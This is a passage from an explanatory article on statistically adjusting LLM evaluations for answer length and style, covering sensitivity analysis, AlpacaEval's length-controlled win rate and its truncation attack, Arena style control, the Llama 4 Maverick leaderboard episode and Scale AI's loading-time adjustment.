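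A prompt's influence does not cancel if it affects the two models differently. Suppose A's developer trained it on many legal documents. Legal questions may then get longer and better answers from A but not from B. Over many prompts, A will win more often when its answers are unusually long, even if length doesn't affect the judge's verdicts. Recording each prompt's topic would help, provided the regression estimates a separate strength for each model on each topic.

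Luck doesn't cancel either, because it varies from answer to answer. In the thoroughness example, the adjustment would still penalize B for its padding even if both models answered identical prompts. Sibling studies have the same weakness, since they cannot control for factors that siblings don't share.

How the evaluator measures the difference in length also matters. If a prompt adds 300 words to answers of 100 and 200 words, the raw difference remains 100, but Arena's measure, which is relative to the combined length, falls from 0.33 to 0.11. A prompt that doubles both lengths doubles the raw difference but does not change Arena's measure. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether model judges favour their own answers, subtracts the average length of all the models' answers to the same prompt from each answer's length, then divides by the spread of those lengths. Neither kind of prompt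 would change this measure. In that study, normalising by the average and spread across all prompts gave comparable results.

### Overlap and the shape of the curve

The two models' answer lengths have to overlap on comparable prompts. Suppose A writes 50 to 150 words on factual questions and 400 to 600 on essay questions, while B writes 400 to 500 on factual questions and 800 to 1,000 on essay questions. The lengths overlap in the pooled data because both models write some 450-word answers, but all of A's are essays and all of B's answer factual questions. Within each kind of question, the two models never write answers of the same length, so the formula from the Washington notes requires averaging over answers that do not exist.

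A regression will still produce a figure because it extends its fitted curve into the gap, but that figure depends on the curve chosen. Suppose a judge's score depends only on length and rises by one point with each doubling, so the models score the same at any given length. Model A writes 100 or 200 words, equally often, and scores 0 or 1. Model B writes 400 or 800 words and scores 2 or 3.

| Formula for length | Estimated lead of B at 300 words |
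|---|---|
| One straight line, same slope for both models | 0.68 |
| A separate straight line for each model | −0.25 |
| One point per doubling of length | 0 |

The common slope fits these scores imperfectly, so an evaluator might reject it. The other two formulas fit the scores perfectly but give different results for 300 words, a length that neither model writes. Collecting more answers of the same lengths wouldn't resolve this difference. Asking both models for 300-word answers would resolve it, but would also change what the evaluator is comparing, since a model may write differently under a length limit.

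The functional form of a Bradley-Terry model raises a further difficulty, because the model is a logistic regression. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) distinguishes confounding from noncollapsibility, in which adding a covariate changes an estimate even though there was no confounding. This happened in the earlier example of answer order, and adding length can likewise increase the estimated differences between language models.

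### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An evaluator who can't rule out a hidden cause can at least work out how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it starts from the omitted-variable formula:

bias = effect of the hidden variable on the score × difference in the hidden variable between the models at equal length

In the thoroughness example these are v and −p, which gives the bias of −p × v found above. In practice nobody knows either number, and an unmeasured variable has no natural units. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, therefore restated the formula in terms of shares of variance, which always lie between 0 and 1. With SE for the standard error of the estimated gap and df for the number of answers minus the number of fitted coefficients, it becomes

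|bias| = SE × √df × √( R²(score) × R²(model) / (1 − R²(model)) )

R²(score) is the share of the remaining variation in scores that the hidden variable explains once the regression has accounted for the model and length. R²(model) is the share it explains of the remaining variation in which model answered, once the regression has accounted for length. The robustness value is the share at which a hidden variable that explained that much of both would reduce the estimate to zero. The tutorial by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, gives it as

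f = |estimate| / (SE × √df)

robustness value = ½ × ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 rated answers, each to a different prompt, and a coin toss decides which of two models writes each one. After adjustment for length, the wordier model trails by 0.30 points, with a standard error of 0.05. The regression has three coefficients, so df is 997, f is 0.19 and the robustness value is 17%. To erase the deficit, a hidden variable would have to explain 17% of both remaining variations, or less of one and correspondingly more of the other. Explaining about 12% of both would be enough to make the deficit statistically insignificant.

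It is hard to say whether 17% is a lot, because R²(model) describes how well thoroughness predicts which model wrote an answer among answers of equal length. Few people have any intuition about that. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, point out this awkwardness and replace the quantity with ones that follow the causal diagram. When the treatment is random, the bias becomes

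|bias| = SE × √df × |r| × √( R²(score) × R²(length) / (1 − R²(length)) )

Here r is the correlation between model and length, which the evaluator can measure. R²(length) is the share of the variation in length within each model that the hidden variable explains. Suppose r is 0.5, so the models' average lengths differ by slightly more than one standard deviation. If thoroughness raises both length and score, the wordier model's corrected gap is as follows.

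| Share of length variation explained by thoroughness | 10% of remaining score variation | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| 30% | −0.14 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| 50% | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.26 |

The deficit disappears when thoroughness explains about 31% of both. That seems quite possible for real answers, since much of the variation in length presumably reflects how much the model had to say, so the deficit in this example would be weak evidence against the wordier model. If r were 0.1, with the other figures unchanged, thoroughness would need to explain about 82% of both. Adjusting for length is least dangerous when the models write similar amounts, but the adjustment is also least needed then.

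An evaluator can also bound the bias by comparing the hidden variable with a measured one. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett derive the largest bias that a hidden variable could cause if it were at most, say, twice as strong as a chosen covariate. An evaluator might count the correct factual claims in each answer, then ask whether the parts of thoroughness that the count misses could plausibly matter twice as much as the count. They warn against plugging the covariate's own shares of variance into the bias formula, because this can badly understate the bias.

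These tools can rule out hidden causes too weak to account for a result, but not stronger ones. Even a high robustness value is not always reassuring. In the thoroughness example, the regression fits so well that the robustness value approaches 100%, yet the whole estimate is spurious because thoroughness explains nearly all the variation in length within each model.

The formulas also assume a linear regression with the same gap between the models at every length. They allow for several hidden variables, including ones that act nonlinearly, but they do not apply directly to Bradley-Terry scores and can't make up for a lack of overlap. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting sensitivity analysis to language-model evaluation as a largely open problem.

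A judge's own bias needs a separate bound. Frauen and colleagues observe that if a judge favours long answers and no unbiased human labels exist, no number of judge scores is enough to recover the effect on users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calculates how far a comparison can be distorted when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. In its example, the new model's true pass rate is 65%, two percentage points higher than the old model's. If the judge recognises good answers from the new model three percentage points less often than good answers from the old one, the measured effect is −0.25 points, so the new model appears slightly worse.

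## Regression adjustment of automated judges

Evaluators who have neither a measure of padding nor unbiased human labels usually adjust the judge's own verdicts for length. Several later corrections copy the method that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, including Arena's style control, which Zilinskas and colleagues trace to that paper.

This regression adjustment builds on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both write an answer. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in the data they analysed had also tended to prefer longer answers.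 Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could raise their rank by writing longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their causal diagram treats length as one of several "undesirable mediators", although they also list the preference for long answers among "known confounders". They cite the controlled direct effect as their inspiration, so they deliberately removed the part of the model's effect that runs through length. The regression can't test their assumption that this part is undesirable. Later users of the method have not always distinguished mediators from confounders. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* uses the same formula but calls length a confounding factor.

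### The three-term model

The formula adds up a term for the model, a term for length and a term for the instruction:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(D/s) + ψ × h)

Here θ is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline, D is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer. The slope φ converts this value into an effect on the verdict.

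In the last term, h is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the tested model's chances depend on that difficulty. Difficulty is a harmless covariate that makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate h for every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 of them. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average what remains over the 805 instructions:

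length-controlled win rate = average of logistic(θ + ψ × h)

Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and h is zero for the instruction. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Without the length term, it is 40%. Giving a model the baseline's length on every prompt is closer to Pearl's natural direct effect than to the controlled one. But the formula contains only the difference in length, so it predicts the same result for any length that the two models share.

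Fitting a separate slope for each model is an improvement in one respect, since some models use extra words better than others. But each φ is then estimated from a single model's 805 comparisons. It measures how much more often the model wins on instructions where its response is longer than the baseline's by more than usual. If those responses are longer because they contain more useful content, removing the length term also removes the benefit of that content.

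### Asking for short and long answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. They argued that a good metric should not change much with these instructions, because users want to compare models, not prompts. The table gives win rates in percent before and after the correction.

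| Model | Concise answers | Standard answers | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo the range shrinks from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it nearly disappears. Claude 2.1's range shrinks only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's widens slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues summarise the test with the standard deviation relative to the average win rate, which falls from about 25% to 10%. Part of that fall comes from these models' higher adjusted win rates rather than a narrower spread.

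The test also assumes that the two prompts change only style. A model trying to be concise can leave out something useful, and an accurate score should then fall. The 8 points that GPT-4 Turbo still loses when prompted to be concise could be remaining bias or a real loss of quality.

The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, a fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers averaged 2,521 characters, fell from 33.2% to 29.7%, slightly below GPT-4.

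### The truncation attack

A developer can exploit the correction by cutting answers short. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had an appropriately low raw win rate of 3.7%, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9% in a version of the regression without safeguards.

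Suppose, for example, that a model leaves 10% of its answers intact and cuts the other 90% to a few characters. The intact answers win 70% of the time and the shortened ones never win, which gives a raw win rate of 7%. Only the intact answers are close to the baseline in length, so the regression predicts a win rate of about 70% at equal length.

Length is a bad control here because the attacker shortens answers that were already going to lose. The regression attributes those losses entirely to length, so it adds back all the wins the model would supposedly have had at full length. Cutting an answer to a few characters does ruin it, but restoring the missing text would only bring back an answer that was already losing. An honest model that writes one line whenever it is stuck would produce a milder version of the same pattern.

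To weaken the attack, Dubois and colleagues added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ. The fit then attributes poor results to the model's strength first and to length only afterwards. This reduced the attacker's score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had no noticeable effect on ordinary models. The protection comes from the size of the penalty, since the regression cannot distinguish whether an answer's shortness caused its failure or resulted from it.

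They also compared their regression with two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other averages two win rates, one for the instructions on which the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those on which it wrote less.

| Correction | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
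|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter cases | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last method is the easiest to game. If only a few answers remain longer than the baseline's and nearly all of them win, those few answers count for half the score.

### Agreement with human votes

The main evidence that the regression removes bias is that the adjusted ranking agrees more closely with human judgments. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. A bootstrap test, which recomputes the difference on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, so even the increase is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

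A larger problem is that Arena's voters reward length too. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models when they adjusted the votes for length and style, and voters in *RSI Arena* (2026) also preferred longer and more formatted answers. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its users may focus on surface features. The better agreement with Arena is therefore evidence that GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, gave length more weight than Arena's voters did. It can't show that the correction removed only bias, because the voters' ranking contains some of the same bias.

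Another explanation for the increase is less favorable to the correction. The models that lost most from the correction were open models fine-tuned with human or automated feedback, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that these models had exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers. If so, length was partly a marker of models that AlpacaEval overrated. Lowering those models' scores would improve the ranking even if the correction was wrong for many individual answers.

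Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with three versions of the Arena ranking.

| Arena ranking | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| The one Dubois and colleagues used | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| August 2024, with more models | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

On the larger August list, the correction barely improves agreement with the raw votes but greatly improves agreement with votes that were also adjusted for length. The second result is weak support for either adjustment, because penalizing wordy models in both rankings will tend to make the rankings agree whether or not the models deserved the penalty.

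### What an early length correction removed

Researchers used regression to adjust for length before AlpacaEval. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. The models' summaries were longer. To estimate the preference at equal length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the choices, using each summary's source and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, then set that logarithm to zero. The preference for the models fell by about 5%, but people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time.

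Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor, but they also note that a longer summary might be better, depending on how one weighs coverage against conciseness. When people rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, coverage had improved the most from training on human feedback. Covering more of a post usually takes more words, so some of the 5% lost when adjusting for length may reflect better coverage.

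In their work on news articles, people rated summaries from 1 to 7. An article's first three sentences, copied as the summary, scored higher than the reference summaries.

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |

Stiennon and colleagues calculated that the copied sentences would score 5.68 if they averaged 314 characters, which cuts their lead over the reference summaries from 0.69 to 0.14. One could equally adjust the reference summaries' score to a length of 475 characters. Their own slope gives a score of 5.77, which leaves a lead of 0.46. Because the slope differs between the two kinds of summary, the size of the correction depends on the length at which they are compared.

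The researchers were surprised by the ratings, so they read the 20 cases out of 143 in which people had rated the copied sentences at least three points above the reference summary. In 13 of them the reference summary had left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. Excluding these cases would raise the references' ratings by about 0.5 points relative to the copied sentences, though excluding one side's worst results always raises its relative rating. Leaving out a key point makes a summary both shorter and worse, so a regression that deducts credit for length partly offsets the penalty for the omission.

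Other papers use simpler methods. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on automated and human feedback, uses a regression whose only input is the ratio of the two responses' lengths. The paper warns that the result depends on the regression having learned the true relation between length and preference. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tried to avoid a regression by asking people to treat each summary's length as its budget and to say which summary used its budget better. People who follow this instruction also adjust for length, but they can see whether the extra words add anything.

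In some data, length and quality coincide so closely that regression can't separate them. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons that people judged. A judge who only counted words would therefore have voted almost the same way as one who recognised quality. When the researchers regenerated the outputs to reverse the difference in length, the share of votes for the best outputs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Based on this change, 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over an even split are attributed to length and 7.0 to everything else. The researchers caution that this split doesn't isolate length bias, since the longer outputs may have held more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed more than length.

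### Models that never write short answers

The prediction at equal length also requires the model's answers and the baseline's to overlap in length, and AlpacaEval doesn't check that they do. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in an appendix to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, nobody can estimate accurately how good they would be at the baseline's length.

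They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, and its length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with its result on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers. Its score there rose only from 41.5 to 43.9, while its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Huang and colleagues report a length of 1,967 characters for the original model's AlpacaEval answers. If the two figures are comparable, the fine-tuned model's answers were about 3,850 characters long, against 2,049 for the baseline.

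The shape of the length term suggests how the score could come out too high. Suppose a model's answers are always two to four standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The function tanh has nearly levelled off by then, so the length term varies only between 0.96φ and 0.999φ. Because the term is almost constant, the regression can't separate the model's strength from the judge's preference for length. The penalty on φ then shifts the estimate towards model strength, so the adjusted score keeps much of the advantage it was supposed to remove. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues establish that missing overlap is a possible cause, but not that this happened to their model.

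One proposal is to ask models for shorter or longer answers when their existing answers don't overlap in length. AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, instead gives the judge a baseline answer similar in length to the model's.

An evaluator who matches answers by length can see any shortage of comparable pairs by counting those that remain. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of language models fine-tuned for medicine, uses 516 questions to compare each model with its version before fine-tuning, then repeats the comparison on only the questions where the two answers are within 20% of each other in length. For four of the models, only 6 to 50 questions qualified.

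Three other models won less often on the matched questions. For one, based on EuroLLM-22B, the win rate fell from 59.0% to 45.5%, and its researchers conclude that results like this partly reflect length. That conclusion is reasonable, but a model may write no more than usual on the questions where its medical training gave it nothing more to say. The win rate on matched questions would then understate the benefit of fine-tuning.

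A similar shortage affects studies that alter a model's internals. *Detection != Reliable Control* reports that suppressing the feature linked to empathy almost always shortened the answers. It therefore describes its adjustment to zero change in length as "a partial extrapolation", and this extrapolation widened the uncertainty. For example, the adjusted estimate for a separate classifier's score was −0.22 (p = 0.06).

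### Correcting reward models

A reward model is an automated judge that gives each answer a single score. Developers train it on human preferences and then use it to train other models. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models were more biased towards longer summaries than people were. They had people make small edits that improved summaries. When such an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

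Huang and colleagues correct reward models without retraining them. They assume that

reward = quality + bias(length)

and estimate the bias by fitting a smooth curve to the rewards of many answers, so that each answer is compared with others of about its own length. Subtracting the curve leaves the corrected reward. The method needs no information about which model wrote an answer or which prompt it answers. On average, it reduced the strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02.

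The curve can be read as bias only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, an assumption Huang and colleagues state openly. Their main test was RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Across 33 reward models, the best version of the method, which also deducts a fixed amount per character, raised the average score by 3.11 points. But always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench, so almost any correction that reduces a judge's preference for longer answers should do well there.

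Huang and colleagues noticed this and tried multiplying the deduction by a constant. For the version without the fixed penalty, the full deduction gained 2.93 points, and 1.4 times the full deduction gained 3.14, the most of any value they tried. So on this collection, the judge works best when it is turned slightly against length. On prompts where longer answers tend to be better, a deduction smaller than the full one would presumably work best. They offer the constant to users who already know how length relates to quality in their own prompts. Users can't learn this from the rewards alone, but they might learn it from human grades. *Skewed Score* (2025) provides a statistical framework for analysing human and automated grades together and testing graders for several biases, including length.

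Huang and colleagues also trained models on the corrected rewards. One Llama model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 51.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.8% after training on the original rewards, and its answers averaged 1,867 characters instead of 2,404. The win rate is not independent evidence, since both the training and the test penalised length. The average score over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following is more informative. In all four combinations of model and reward model, this average was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher with the corrected rewards than with the original ones, although it stayed below the level before training.

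### The case from incentives

These training results suggest that a length-corrected score may be worth having even when it misstates quality, if it stops developers from padding responses. AlpacaEval's history supports this. Its designers had tolerated a preference for length that people shared, and the trouble began when models exploited it on the leaderboard.

The economists Frankel and Kartik formalize this argument in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). When people can manipulate the data behind a decision, they do so more as the decision depends more heavily on the data, which makes the data less informative. Frankel and Kartik show that the decision-maker should therefore commit in advance to using the data less than would otherwise seem best.

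In the earlier example of substance and padding, padding raised the raw score. After the full adjustment, a unit of padding lowered the score by 0.25 and a unit of substance raised it by 0.25. Both numbers were wrong as measurements, but a developer who responded to them to climb a leaderboard would add substance and cut padding.

In the same example, the full adjustment seems harsher than it needs to be. A deduction of slightly more than 0.5 per unit of length would be enough to remove the gain from padding, and it would leave a unit of substance with almost 0.5 instead of 0.25. Frankel and Kartik likewise conclude that manipulable data should be used less but not ignored. Under a harsh adjustment, worked examples may earn almost nothing, which gives developers little reason to include them. A correction can also create a new incentive to game the score while removing an old one, as the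 truncation attack shows.

The defence also applies only where developers respond to the score. It is a good reason for a public leaderboard to correct for length, but a much weaker one for a company choosing between two finished models, because the company's private comparison deters nobody and the company must still rely on a distorted score.

### Length-controlled Arena-Hard

Many researchers now report raw and adjusted scores together, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does for AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has its own length correction. The benchmark originally consisted of 500 difficult prompts, selected automatically from sources such as Chatbot Arena, with a language model as the judge. The correction adds the relative difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model without changing the answers or verdicts.

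Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used the second version of Arena-Hard to test a training method called QGLAS. It rewards an answer for being short only if it is better than average for its prompt. They applied QGLAS to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with training on quality alone and with two other methods of length control, GR³ and GRLC. These are the scores on the benchmark's hard prompts.

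| Training | Standard score | Length-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.63 | 15.03 |
| Quality alone | 21.03 | 16.60 |
| GR³ | 17.07 | 14.07 |
| GRLC | 20.13 | 16.93 |
| QGLAS | 20.40 | 17.30 |

Training on quality alone scores higher than QGLAS before the correction and lower afterwards. Weng and colleagues give the reversal little weight because the uncertainty intervals of the two adjusted scores overlap. The correction had a larger effect on the gain from training on quality alone, which fell from 5.4 points over the original model to 1.6. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, the same correction reduced the gain from 31.7 points to 27.3.

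Weng and colleagues justify the correction by saying that length can confound judgments of preference. But in this comparison length is a mediator, because the training changed it, and they acknowledge that additional tokens can improve an answer's coverage and justification. The table doesn't show whether training taught the model to explain difficult points more fully, in which case the correction removed part of a real improvement, or to ramble, in which case the 1.6 points are closer to the truth.

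Weng and colleagues had a better way to compare QGLAS with the rival methods, GR³ and GRLC. They chose settings at which all three produced nearly the same number of tokens on average (5,296 to 5,447 on the hard prompts) and had the judge compare their answers directly. QGLAS scored 58.7 against GR³ and 55.1 against GRLC, where 50 is an even result. Because the average lengths were so close, this comparison needed no length term.

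## Regression adjustment of human votes

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena site, applied the same kind of regression to people's votes. It wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked surprisingly high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* (Li et al., 2024), which introduced style control, attributes part of both results to length and formatting.

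### Arena's style control

Style control adds the relative differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS normalised these differences so that their coefficients could be compared, and fitted three versions of the regression.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
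| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Assuming one unit of a normalised feature is one standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation is equivalent to about 43 points on the leaderboard scale. Between two equally strong models, that advantage would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. The same advantage in lists is equivalent to about 5 points. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor.

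In the second row of the table, where the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large as in the first. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the 0.111 for lists partly reflects length. Similarly, the 0.249 for length presumably partly reflects substance, because fuller answers tend to be longer and the regression has no variable for substance. LMSYS could correct the first error because tokens are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable count of substance, so the size of the second error is unknown.

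LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and did not account for this, and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably. Models can share a rank in this table because Arena does not separate scores that are too close to distinguish.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
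| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After adjustment, four models that had tied for sixth place ranked anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th, 8th or 10th, depending on which features the analyst included. Controlling for formatting moved it further than controlling for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. This is because the adjustment to a model's score is the coefficient times the difference between its responses and its opponents' on that feature, and Claude 3 Opus presumably used little formatting. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

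The new ranking better matched the anecdotal view that Claude had been ranked too low. This is weak support for the adjustment, since that view was the reason for trying it.

### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to an answer's emotional tone. The researchers counted the emoji in each answer and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. They then included these features in the regression along with length and formatting.

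| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |

Length still has by far the largest coefficient, about eight times that of a very positive tone. The number of emoji has almost no association with winning once the other features are in the regression. When Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, which suggests that cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more formatted.

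Chen and colleagues also compared the tones directly, without adjusting for anything else. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. They think this happens because some visitors ask the model to roast them, and prefer an answer that does so to one that politely declines. In those cases, the tone is part of the answer's substance. Because the regression has no term for what the user asked for, its coefficient for a very negative tone averages over prompts that called for one and prompts that did not, and is close to zero.

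This adjustment lowered the rankings of two models known for their expressive style, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of the plainer Claude 3.7. Chen and colleagues repeat the earlier caveat that a positive tone may accompany better answers, though for Maverick there was other evidence about what had happened.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

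Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, now Arena, for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version that developers could download was different, and users soon noticed that its answers were plainer.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who read the contests was baffled that voters kept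 choosing wordy and often wrong answers. This is only one reporter's impression, but *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

With style control switched on, the experimental model dropped from second place to fifth. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

This is the strongest example in favor of adjusting human votes. Meta had tuned the model to win votes, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers, and the adjustment moved its rank in the direction that later evidence supported. The argument from incentives also applies here.

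The adjustment was much less useful for detecting the problem. A drop of three places is unremarkable, given that Grok-2-mini had fallen twelve places when LMSYS first tried style control. The published contests and the test of the downloadable model exposed the difference. The gap between 5th and 32nd doesn't measure how much style the regression missed, because the two versions were different models and the downloadable one may have been weaker in substance too.

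The scores are as hard to interpret as the ranks. The experimental model had 1417 points before adjustment and 1307 after, but most of that 110-point drop may not be specific to Maverick. Arena fixes its scale by holding an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Any model whose answers are longer and more formatted than Mixtral's therefore loses points when style control is on.

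Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that LMArena later changed its rules for developers. A rule requiring the tested model to be the released one addresses this kind of customisation more directly than a regression can, because it doesn't require estimating what length is worth.

### When users seem to prefer waiting

A leaderboard from the data company Scale AI is the clearest example of how this kind of adjustment can go wrong. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally shows them a second answer from another model, hides both models' names and lets them choose the answer they prefer. The leaderboard computes scores using a Bradley-Terry model with three style terms: the differences between the answers in length, number of Markdown elements (such as headings,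 lists and bold text) and loading time.

Scale AI justifies the length term by the strength of the association between length and winning. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67% of the time. If the order on the screen makes no difference, the remaining 13% or so are ties, and the longer answer wins about 77% of the comparisons that have a winner. These raw figures also include any difference in quality between models that write long answers and models that don't. A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so in some comparisons one model may have done the whole task while the other only sketched it.

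The coefficients for length and formatting were positive, as Scale AI expected. The coefficient for loading time was also positive, so users tended to prefer the slower answer even after the regression controlled for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured cause could explain the association instead.

Because the coefficient is positive, adjusting for loading time lowers the scores of slow models, especially those that reason at length before they answer. The effect is easy to see in three Claude models that Scale AI tested with and without this extended thinking.

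| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for loading time only | All three adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 7 | 8 | 8 |

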